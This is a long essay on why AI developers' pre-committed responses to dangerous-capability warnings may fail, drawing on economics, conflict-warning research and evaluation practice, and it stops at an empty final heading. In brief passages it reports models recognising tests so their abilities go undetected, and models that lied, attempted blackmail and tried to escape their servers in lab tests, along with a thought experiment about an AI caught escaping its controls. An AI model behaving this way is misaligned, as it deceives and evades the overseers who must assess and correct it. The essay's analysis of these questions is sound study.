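# Why credible warnings of AI danger fail to trigger pre-committed responses

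## From warning to response: the terms and the steps

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, many of them have publicly promised that if a model turns out to have certain dangerous abilities, such as coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, they will add protections, hold the model back or stop developing it. No model had these abilities when the companies wrote the promises. Now that tests have begun to flag such abilities, companies have sometimes responded as promised, sometimes done less, and sometimes rewritten the promise. The question is why their responses have differed, and what makes a company keep such a promise when doing so is expensive.

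A *warning* here means evidence that a serious harm has become more likely. It can come from a test, an incident or a knowledgeable person. Many warnings about AI models come from *capability evaluations*, which test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Some consist of multiple-choice questions about virology. Others are *uplift studies*, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

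A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users ask for and limit who gets access. They also guard the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them has the model. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy setting out its danger levels, tests and promised responses. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical.

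### If-then commitments

Most of these frameworks rest on a single form of promise, which Holden Karnofsky set out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. An *if-then commitment* is a public promise of the form "if this trigger is met, then we will do that". The *trigger* is the condition, stated in advance, whose fulfilment should set off the response. Where the condition is a level of dangerous ability in a model, the trigger is a *capability threshold*. (Karnofsky's own word is "tripwire".)

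Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, so well that the person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He roughly defines the person as someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and a substantial chance as above 10 percent or so. If a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not "deploy or even store" the model until it can.

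The word "store" makes the promise much harder to keep than it first looks. An unreleased model on a company's servers can still be stolen, so the duty begins before there is any product to delay. Karnofsky himself noted that the developer would probably have to pause development once the warning signs appeared, or it would end up holding a model it had promised not to hold. He also suggested a buffer, so that the response starts when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, not when it is plainly there.

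People who disagree about the future can sign the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects dangerous models next year gets protections next year, while someone who thinks the danger is fantasy has agreed to little more than running some tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the advantage for planning, which is that the commitments fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. The commitments can also change hiring inside companies, according to Painter (2025), policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter says that leaders hire for security work earlier once they see that it could one day delay their next model.

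Karnofsky wrote that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to back these promises. In the meantime, he allowed for an *escape clause*, which lets a developer relax its commitment, for example if a competitor that has promised nothing is close to building a more capable model. METR's suggested wording for such a clause would require the developer to first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, then tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its work was no longer safe.

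### Who has promised what

Anthropic (2023) published the first RSP in September of that year. It committed the company to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic explained the need for such a policy by comparing AI to a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December.

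The idea became something like an industry standard in May 2024, when sixteen companies made a joint commitment at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish frameworks and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below their thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 there were twelve published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. So a company can have a safety framework without making the full promise Karnofsky described. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published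 no framework, according to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Six steps from warning to response

Conflict-prevention researchers call the distance between receiving a warning and acting on it the *warning-response gap*. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why officials accept some warnings but ignore others, disbelieve them or "simply" fail to act. These failures happen at different points, so for AI models it helps to split the path from warning to response into six steps.

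1. *Signal*: a piece of evidence turns up.
2. *Finding*: evaluators conclude what the evidence shows about the model.
3. *Declaration*: someone with the authority to do so states that the trigger is met.
4. *Decision*: the company's leaders choose what to do.
5. *Action*: staff carry out the choice.
6. *Check*: someone, ideally an outsider, confirms that they did.

Heron is a hypothetical AI model. Its developer has promised that if a model gives novices substantial help in making a known pathogen, the company will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to extract that help and its weights are safe from criminal hackers.

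The signal comes late in training. Heron beats expert virologists on a written test, and a biologist whom the company hired to probe it reports that it caught a mistake in her protocol. The company could easily have missed this. A model that appears to lack an ability can reveal it under different prompts or with better tools, so careless testing produces no signal. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, and this could keep dangerous abilities from being detected. Even when testing does produce a signal, it may lead to no action. Meyer and Otto, in *How to warn*, distinguish signs and indications from warnings, and a score in a spreadsheet is only a sign. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence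 officers, treats persuasively communicating the warning to people with the authority to act as a separate job.

Heron's evaluators then run an uplift study. Sixty volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for the real work, thirty with Heron and thirty with a search engine. Fourteen of the Heron group finish, compared with six of the others. The evaluators conclude that Heron gives novices real help. But a sceptical colleague could object that the sample is small, that the stand-in is easier than the real thing, or that Heron had memorised this particular protocol. These objections are reasonable, so the chain is weak at this step. Painter describes another way a finding can be lost, when a company publishes its test results as an exploration of what the model can do without ever showing that they set an upper limit on its abilities. Doubt can also lead to caution.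 Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, or that further testing would show they had.

Next, somebody has to declare that fourteen against six counts as "substantial help". This step can fail through *reinterpretation*, which means reading a trigger or a promised response, after the fact, as requiring less than its wording suggested. Heron's developer might decide that "novices" meant people with no science education at all, and that too many of the volunteers had taken biology at school. The trigger would then count as unmet, even though no one had disputed the finding.

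A developer also cannot declare that a trigger has been met if its framework has none for the danger that appears. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High, but the Mythos Preview result triggered nothing in Anthropic's RSP, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions, but no commitment required it to.

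Suppose Heron's head of safety declares that the trigger has been met. The decision then passes to people with a launch date. They can keep the promise, invoke an escape clause, or grant a *waiver*, a formal decision to go ahead although the trigger has been met. OpenAI's arrangements separate the declaration from the decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two reports the advisory group works from, one on whether the model has crossed a threshold and one on whether the safeguards are good enough. These arrangements make clear who decides. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), other frameworks sometimes leave this unclear.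 An alarming finding can then circulate for weeks among people who each believe the decision is someone else's.

If the leaders decide to hold Heron back until the safeguards are ready, someone still has to build them. Anthropic conceded in its first RSP that meeting its higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs. The work can also overwhelm a small company. Painter recounts a conversation about a firm of thirty people that might have to halt its research and put everyone on security. The most likely failure at this step is easy to miss, because the company releases Heron with filters that stop the obvious questions but not rephrased versions of them, and can truthfully say that it added safeguards.

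Only a check would catch that, such as an outside auditor trying the rephrased questions and inspecting the defences around the weights. For real frameworks, Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply and no standardised audits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found across twelve developers that the commitments are also often too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company kept them.

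### Four outcomes

The company can give *no response* and release Heron on schedule. It can give a *weaker response than promised*, adding the filters but not doing the outside testing. It can *change the promise* by editing its framework so that a model like Heron no longer meets the trigger, or so that meeting it no longer blocks release. Or it can give the *promised response* and wait to release Heron. OpenAI, for example, introduced deployment safeguards, started a restricted-access programme and published the test results after it classified GPT-5.5 as High. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* counts this as a threshold commitment that worked.

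A changed promise is awkward to judge because developers said from the start that they would revise their frameworks, and they should, given how young the science is. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP since September 2023. Some revisions are maintenance, such as replacing a test that measured the wrong thing. But deleting a duty just before it falls due has the same practical effect as a waiver, without anyone having to sign one. To tell the two apart, one has to know when the change came relative to the warning and whether the new text requires less.

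The outcome alone also doesn't show how far a warning got. In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue that a warning's impact should be measured more finely than by whether prevention followed. Better reporting is the remedy if Heron's chief executive never heard about the uplift study, but it would change nothing if the chief executive heard about the study, believed it and released the model anyway.

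### Credible warnings that turn out false

A warning is credible if a reasonable person with no stake in the matter, knowing only what was known at the time, would act on it or at least investigate. It helps if the source has worked with the model directly, if others can repeat the test, and if the claim is specific enough to be wrong. The definition does not depend on how things turned out, because an ignored warning was not necessarily a good one. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that Christoph Meyer, the political scientist behind much of this work on conflict warnings, began by suspecting that writers on disasters exaggerate how good the warnings were and underestimate how hard it was to know whom to believe.

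A warning can also contain several claims, which Meyer and colleagues divide into claims about knowledge, relevance and action. In Heron's case, these would be that the model helps novices make a pathogen, that this matters to a company about to release it, and that the company should wait. An if-then commitment is meant to settle relevance and action years ahead, so that only the knowledge claim is left to argue about. Reinterpreting or waiving the commitment reopens the questions of relevance and action.

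Even a careful test will raise false alarms. Suppose ten in every hundred models are dangerous, and an evaluation catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag nine of the ten dangerous models and nine of the ninety harmless ones. Half of its alarms are false, even though nobody made a mistake and an alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 50 percent. Buffers deliberately add early alarms, because they start the response before a model is dangerous.

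A company that keeps its promise will therefore sometimes delay a model unnecessarily, and it may never find out which delays were unnecessary. If Heron's developer holds the model back for three months and nobody ever uses it to make a pathogen, the warning may have been false, or the safeguards may have worked.

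## Theory: why a promise to stop is hard to keep when the moment comes

Heron's developer made its promise before Heron existed, when there was nothing to delay. The promise immediately reassured regulators and helped the company hire researchers who cared about safety. By the time the uplift study's results arrive, the company has already had those benefits, and only the delay remains. Its leaders can therefore want to break the promise even if nobody there has become greedier or more careless.

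### Plans that stop being the best choice

Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* when it is the best plan at the outset but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect them. But people know that the dams will be worth their cost once the houses are standing, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Everyone acts sensibly at each step, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

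The general argument needs only two periods. People choose an action x₁ in the first period, partly because of the policy π₂ they expect in the second. A planner who fixes everything at the start counts both the direct effect of π₂ on welfare and the effect of expecting π₂ on x₁. A planner who waits until the second period counts only the direct effect, because people have already chosen x₁. The two planners will generally choose differently unless π₂ has no influence on x₁, or x₁ makes no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that the planner who waits is neither stupid nor short-sighted, since that planner still considers the whole future.

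Heron's customers and investors are like the people who build on the flood plain. They doubt that the company will stop, so they plan products and lend money around the launch date, and the losses they would suffer from a halt become reasons not to stop. The problem is worse for an AI company than for the government, because the government wanted to keep builders away. An AI company wants customers and investors, so it has little reason to convince them that it might halt.

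Time inconsistency would tempt a company to break its promise even if everything had gone as expected, but outsiders may be unable to tell this from an honest revision. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the *Odyssey*. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and tells the crew to ignore his later orders. The crew know to trust his earlier orders because the Sirens' song deranges anyone who hears it. An executive who wants to release Heron is harder to judge, because they may be swayed by a launch date but may also know far more about the model than the people who wrote the policy did.

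The social theorist Elster once described constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. In a book also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) explains a change of mind, using the detail that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that people in politics only ever try to bind others, which Elster finds too stark but closer to the truth than the earlier view. An AI company's founders may likewise want to bind their successors, or hope that rivals will copy the promise. Few companies have an equivalent of the wax, so the staff can hear the order if the chief executive who made the promise countermands it.

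### Ways of tying one's own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked how someone could make a promise believable when everyone knows they would later prefer to break it. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, any higher price would leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

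Schelling points out that the seller can defeat this trick by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. So the third party has to be hard to reach, or have its own reasons never to bargain, such as a business that depends on a reputation for refusing. This is a useful test for anyone who is supposed to hold an AI company to its word. A board that speaks to the chief executive every week is easy to reach, while an outside auditor that earns its living by being strict is harder to sway, provided the company can't hire a different one.

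Kydland and Prescott propose rules that are simple enough for any departure to be obvious and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. An AI company could similarly decide that amendments to its framework never apply to a model already in training. Heron's developer could then still improve its policy, but couldn't change it in order to release Heron.

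Buol and Vaughan (2003), however, argue in *Rules vs. Discretion* that discretion can work better than rigid rules when the future is uncertain and people believe the decision-maker, for instance because that person is largely shielded from political pressure. AI developers face that uncertainty, but the people exercising discretion at an AI company work for the firm that loses money by waiting, so they lack that independence.

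### Who decides what the words mean

Even a company that intends to keep its promise has to work out what it promised. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that opens beside a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance, and ten years later ash turns out to be the one that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. For Hart, the critical question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide what it leaves out. He calls this the *residual control right*, and in this example the mine's owner holds it.

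Heron's term "substantial help" plays the same role as "pure coal" in the power plant's contract. Heron wrote the term, decides what it means, and faces a delay if it reads the term strictly. The public is in a weaker position than the power plant, which signed the contract and can renegotiate it or buy the mine. A safety framework usually has one author, who can rewrite it alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes this weakness in frontier developers' voluntary commitments generally.

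Schelling, who called this kind of reinterpretation casuistry, explains that open surrender damages a negotiator's reputation, so a negotiator who wants to give way looks for an excuse, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". A vague term in the commitment provides that excuse. Numbers are less vague, but Schelling also observes that an arbitrary figure is hard to defend. If the threshold is 10 percent and a model scores 11, somebody will ask why the threshold is 10. A threshold is easier to defend if the framework explains why that number was chosen.

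Venture capitalists often leave open what a struggling start-up should do, according to research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg that Hart describes. Their contracts may instead give them control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, even if nobody has broken a promise. An AI framework could similarly hand the release decision to people who have no stake in the launch once a trigger is met. The people writing the framework would no longer need to foresee the right response, but they would still need a measure that both sides can verify. A company's earnings are much easier to verify than whether Heron helps novices make a pathogen. Hart's theory also implies a drawback, since managers who expect to lose control have less reason to develop new ideas.

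Economists have disputed the theory behind this. According to VoxEU's *Oliver Hart and the nature of the firm*, Hart largely moved on from residual control rights after a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Roughly, they argued that people who can foresee what they stand to gain or lose can contract around events they can't describe, by agreeing on a procedure for reporting later what happened. This is a serious objection to the theory as an account of why firms exist, but it is less reassuring about safety frameworks, because the procedure needs a second party who can see what happened and enforce the agreement. The public outside an AI company often can't do either. In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2024), Hart and David Frydlinger propose guiding principles as another way to handle the gaps. Heron's developer could adopt the principle that doubtful results count as meeting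 the trigger, which would at least put the burden of argument on whoever wants to release.

### The race

A company that pauses alone may let its rivals take the lead. If they are less careful, the world still gets the dangerous model, but from a worse developer. Anthropic has used this argument, and even people who fear AI find it hard to dismiss.

In a game from *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each earns 1.0 if both are safe and 2.0 if both are unsafe. If they choose differently, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development therefore earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. However, a company can lose everything it has earned at the end of the race, and its unsafe choices raise that risk. A race lasts nine rounds on average. Against a rival that is always unsafe, nine safe rounds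 earn 5.4 and nine unsafe rounds earn 18. If one ignores the prize for winning and assumes that safe play carries no risk, the unsafe company's chance of losing everything has to exceed 70 percent before safe play earns more on average.

In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab, even though a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy every lab's stake. In September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The paper predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much of its resources to put into research.

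But a company with a lead can pause for a time without falling behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can each race, pause or do something in between. In one pattern of play, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Such restraint is easier to sustain if the firms bear some of society's losses. If Heron's developer is six months ahead, ten weeks of work on safeguards need not use up its whole lead. The race argument is therefore a much better reason for refusing an open-ended halt than for refusing to finish the safeguards, although a company can invoke it for both.

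Another reply to the race argument is that a visible pause could change what everyone else does. A company that gives up revenue because of alarming test results provides better evidence that it believes its own warning than one that only announces them. Rivals might then pause too, or governments might require them to. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), complains that safety researchers take on the huge difficulties of making AI safe with enthusiasm, yet treat the difficulties of slowing it down as a reason to give up. Grace doesn't think it's obvious that slowing down is harder.

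Whether a pause would spread depends on whether rivals fear the same danger, and one that doesn't may see a chance to get ahead. A joint pause also needs some deterrent against cheating, and the obvious one is a threat to resume racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how great danger can make an agreement harder to enforce even as it makes the agreement more valuable. In its scenario, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of disaster, while cooperating through a 36-month pause carries 2.3 percent. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by running such a dangerous race, so its threat isn't credible. Safety research done during the pause makes racing more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can then last until month 10.4. If the race risk is 28 percent, the threat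 is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less, and the agreement holds only through month 0.1. These dates depend heavily on the assumptions.

### What an alarm is worth

The race argument assumes that the company believes the warning, but Heron's chief executive may reasonably doubt it, since dangerous models could be rare. Suppose that only 2 percent of models are dangerous, and that the test from the earlier example detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 18 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones, so about 15.5 percent of its alarms are real. The chief executive can then truthfully tell the board that the alarm is probably false.

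An alarm can justify a delay even if it is probably false. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-week delay costs the company $1.3 billion, and that releasing a dangerous model without the delay would cause an average of $100 billion in avoidable harm. After an alarm, the model has a 15.5 percent chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm from releasing it is $15.5 billion, about twelve times the cost of waiting. After a clean test, the chance of danger falls to about 0.2 percent and the expected harm to roughly $0.2 billion, so releasing the model makes sense. For society, delaying after an alarm is worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than about $8.4 billion in avoidable harm.

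A second test can help before the company commits to the full delay. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second alarm raises the chance of danger to 62 percent. But independence is hard to achieve. If Heron has memorised the protocol that both tests use, both will be wrong.

### When keeping the promise pays

The company doesn't bear all of that harm. A purely self-interested firm keeps its promise if

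C < p × (F + R) + s × H

where C is the cost of delay, p the chance of being caught breaking the promise, F the fine, R the value of the reputation it would lose, H the expected harm that delay would prevent, and s the share of that harm that falls on the company itself.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The other figures in this example are illustrative. A company of that size holds back its newest model and loses a tenth of its revenue for ten weeks while older models keep selling, so C = $1.3 billion. The fine is $1 million, which the company earns in under eight minutes. Lost customers, departing staff and stricter regulation would cost it $4 billion, and it bears 5 percent of the $15.5 billion in expected harm, or $0.78 billion.

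If a breach is certain to become public, the right-hand side comes to about $4.8 billion and the company waits. If the chance of that is only 10 percent and nothing else changes, the right-hand side is about $1.2 billion and the company releases. The decision changes from releasing to waiting at a chance of around 13 percent.

The promise can therefore fail at the point where someone has to declare the trigger met. Once Heron's head of safety has formally declared the trigger met, many people know, and a release would clearly break the promise. Before then, only a few evaluators have seen the results of the uplift study. A company that would keep its promise after a declaration may still do better by never making that declaration. Nobody has to lie, because someone can call the study inconclusive or decide that a further test can wait until after launch. Leaders may not notice that they are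 doing this. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds".

Outsiders have often had little chance of finding out whether a promise was kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined eight promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. Nobody had set up a way to monitor them, and two years later what many companies had done was still highly uncertain from public information. At least one company scored zero on five of the eight. Schelling had warned that staking one's reputation on a promise works only if the audience can see both the promise and the outcome.

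In the illustration, doubling the fine raises the company's expected cost of going ahead by $100,000. Doubling the chance of being caught, from 10 to 20 percent, raises it by $400 million, which is enough to make the company wait. So publishing test results, or letting an outsider see them, can do far more than doubling a fine of this size.

The rule leaves out that some leaders keep promises because they gave their word, and that people within a company disagree. Competition raises C if a delay would make the company lose market share for good, and it lowers H if a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway.

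False alarms weaken the arrangement over time. Even if the test works as described, there is a 43 percent chance that its first five alarms are all false. After five needless delays, leaders might conclude that the test flags 30 percent of harmless models. If so, they would put the chance that the next alarm is real at 6 percent, and their estimate of the company's own share of the expected harm would fall to $0.29 billion. The company would then release the model even with a 20 percent chance of being caught. The leaders may be wrong about the test, because a run of false alarms is weak evidence of how often it flags harmless models unless they also know how many harmless models passed.

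*The Lemoine Effect*, from the same online supplement, describes a similar decline across a whole society. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The essay argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it. The subject is then hard to raise again, even after the technology has improved. The essay offers examples rather than measurements, but the risk it describes is real for any company that sets its triggers very low.

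### Would a visible incident change this?

A *warning shot* is a visible AI incident that falls short of catastrophe. Some people expect such incidents to convince people of the danger where test scores can't. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor expects AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. The contributor thinks this will convince most people that there is a serious problem, but doubts that any event would change the minds of half of all sceptics. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that AI now looks more likely to improve unevenly, with visible failures on the way, than to go from harmless to unstoppable in one step.

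Sceptics reply that warnings have already come. *Will there be warning shots?* lists models that lied to researchers, attempted blackmail and tried to escape their servers in laboratory tests, and calls the world's reaction "a collective shrug". The incidents were easy to discount because the behaviour was rare and the settings were contrived. A larger disaster might not help either. If a terrorist made a weapon with a model's help, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The essay cites COVID-19 as a precedent, since governments did not ban the riskiest virus research afterwards, even though many experts thought the pandemic might have started with a laboratory leak.

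The shrug account dates from August 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development of AI capabilities, and six companies signed the White House accord. Both count against the claim that only a disaster can change anyone's position. But if the model of the accord is right, companies can respond visibly to concern about AI without slowing down at all.

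Buck Shlegeris (2024), who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a much starker warning in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagines that a company whose models do nearly all of its research catches one of them trying to escape its controls, and he isn't sure the company would stop. Colleagues could say that models do strange things all the time, that one incident proves little about the model's aims, and that a competitor is only months behind. Although this thought experiment can't establish what a real company would do, it shows how little a dramatic event changes the incentives, since colleagues can doubt the finding and invoke the race just as they would after a bad test score. These arguments would be harder to make if others could reproduce the behaviour.

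The optimists' prediction depends on failures that look like malice and happen visibly, at a large scale. One participant in *Warning shots a theory* adds that most people change their beliefs about such things after something visceral, and seldom because of an abstract prediction. The sceptics think an event can act as a warning only if its audience understands it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster alarms people only if they already have some idea of what it means. Otherwise they may find a near miss reassuring, just as some people treat the close calls of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was never going to happen.

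*Will there be warning shots?* accepts that a modest AI disaster could provoke a drastic response if people in government had one ready. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. This suggests that the response to a shock depends heavily on what people had planned before it, though the example is hardly encouraging about the quality of such responses. A proposal in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction?* is to get decision-makers to agree now that a particular event would be a tipping point for action. That would be another if-then commitment, and somebody would still have to declare that the event had happened.

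## Model testing: why an evaluation seldom gives a clear yes

Before anyone can declare a trigger met, evaluators have to turn test scores into a finding about danger. They pick a specific threat and design a harmless task that resembles part of it, because they can't ask amateurs to build a weapon with a model's help and count the successes. They then get the best performance they can out of the model, compare the result with some standard, and judge what it implies about the real threat. A different choice at any of these steps can change the finding.

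### From a score to a finding

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and risks released with the model, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

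Two months later, Anthropic again had to decide whether a model had reached CB-2, this time Mythos 5.2. Participants, including experts on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), wrote research reports with the model's help, and graders scored them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated minor variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

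The decision seems reasonable, since a fast assistant with poor judgement doesn't replace an expert. Mowshowitz agrees with it, but he thinks Anthropic should say what higher score would have met the threshold. If the cut-off were a feasibility score of 5, for example, outsiders could track scores as they approached it. Without a stated cut-off, they learn that the threshold has been reached only when Anthropic announces it.

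Anthropic does have a numerical cut-off for AI research, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of development caused by AI. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show such a doubling. Applying the cut-off requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. According to Mowshowitz, who objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not met its research threshold, METR put the speed-up at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. That range runs from just below the cut-off to well above it, so it doesn't clearly show whether the cut-off was met. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even though METR had unusual access to company data.

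The dispute also shows how easily people can confuse whether the risk is low with whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets an early warning threshold so that it will respond while the risk is still low. An executive who argues that the threshold can't have been crossed because the risk is low removes that margin of safety.

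### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Evaluators use a *rule-out test* to show that a model lacks something it would need to be dangerous. If it can't answer basic questions about virology, it probably can't coach an amateur through making a virus. But answering them correctly doesn't show that it can. To show that, evaluators need a *rule-in test*, which comes close enough to the real harm that success is evidence of the danger. A laboratory trial with novices is one example. Rule-in tests are slow, expensive and sometimes too dangerous to run, so developers start with quizzes and short tasks.

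These tests become less useful as models improve. Suppose again that ten in every hundred models are dangerous, and that all ten pass a virology quiz. If 18 of the 90 harmless models also pass, the quiz clears the other 72, and a pass raises the chance of danger from 10 percent to 36 percent. If 81 of the 90 harmless models pass a few years later, the quiz clears only nine, and a pass raises the chance of danger to 11 percent, so a pass neither rules out danger nor gives much evidence of it.

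This has happened with tests of software and research ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion may well have been right, but METR could no longer base it on the model failing a test. It relied partly on the trend across earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and signs of weak judgement, such as occasional misreadings of nuanced instructions.

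Anthropic's own tests ran into the same limit. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company still called the risk from automated research low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests had *saturated*, meaning that models score too near the top for the results to distinguish them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post by METR researchers, still reported the problem. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

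When tests saturate, evaluators fall back on weaker evidence. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic then cited METR's findings as consistent with its own. The findings did agree, but this is weaker support than it sounds because much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten business days and noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific Anthropic threshold.

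*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more generally that testing can establish a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper one, because better prompts, tools or training might turn a failure into a success. This is strictly true but can mislead, because for misuse by people, as Barnett and Thiergart accept, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. If a serious team fails for months, that is some evidence that a lone amateur would fail too. It is much weaker evidence about what a hostile government could do, or about a model acting on its own that can use abilities its testers never found.

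### Who has to prove what

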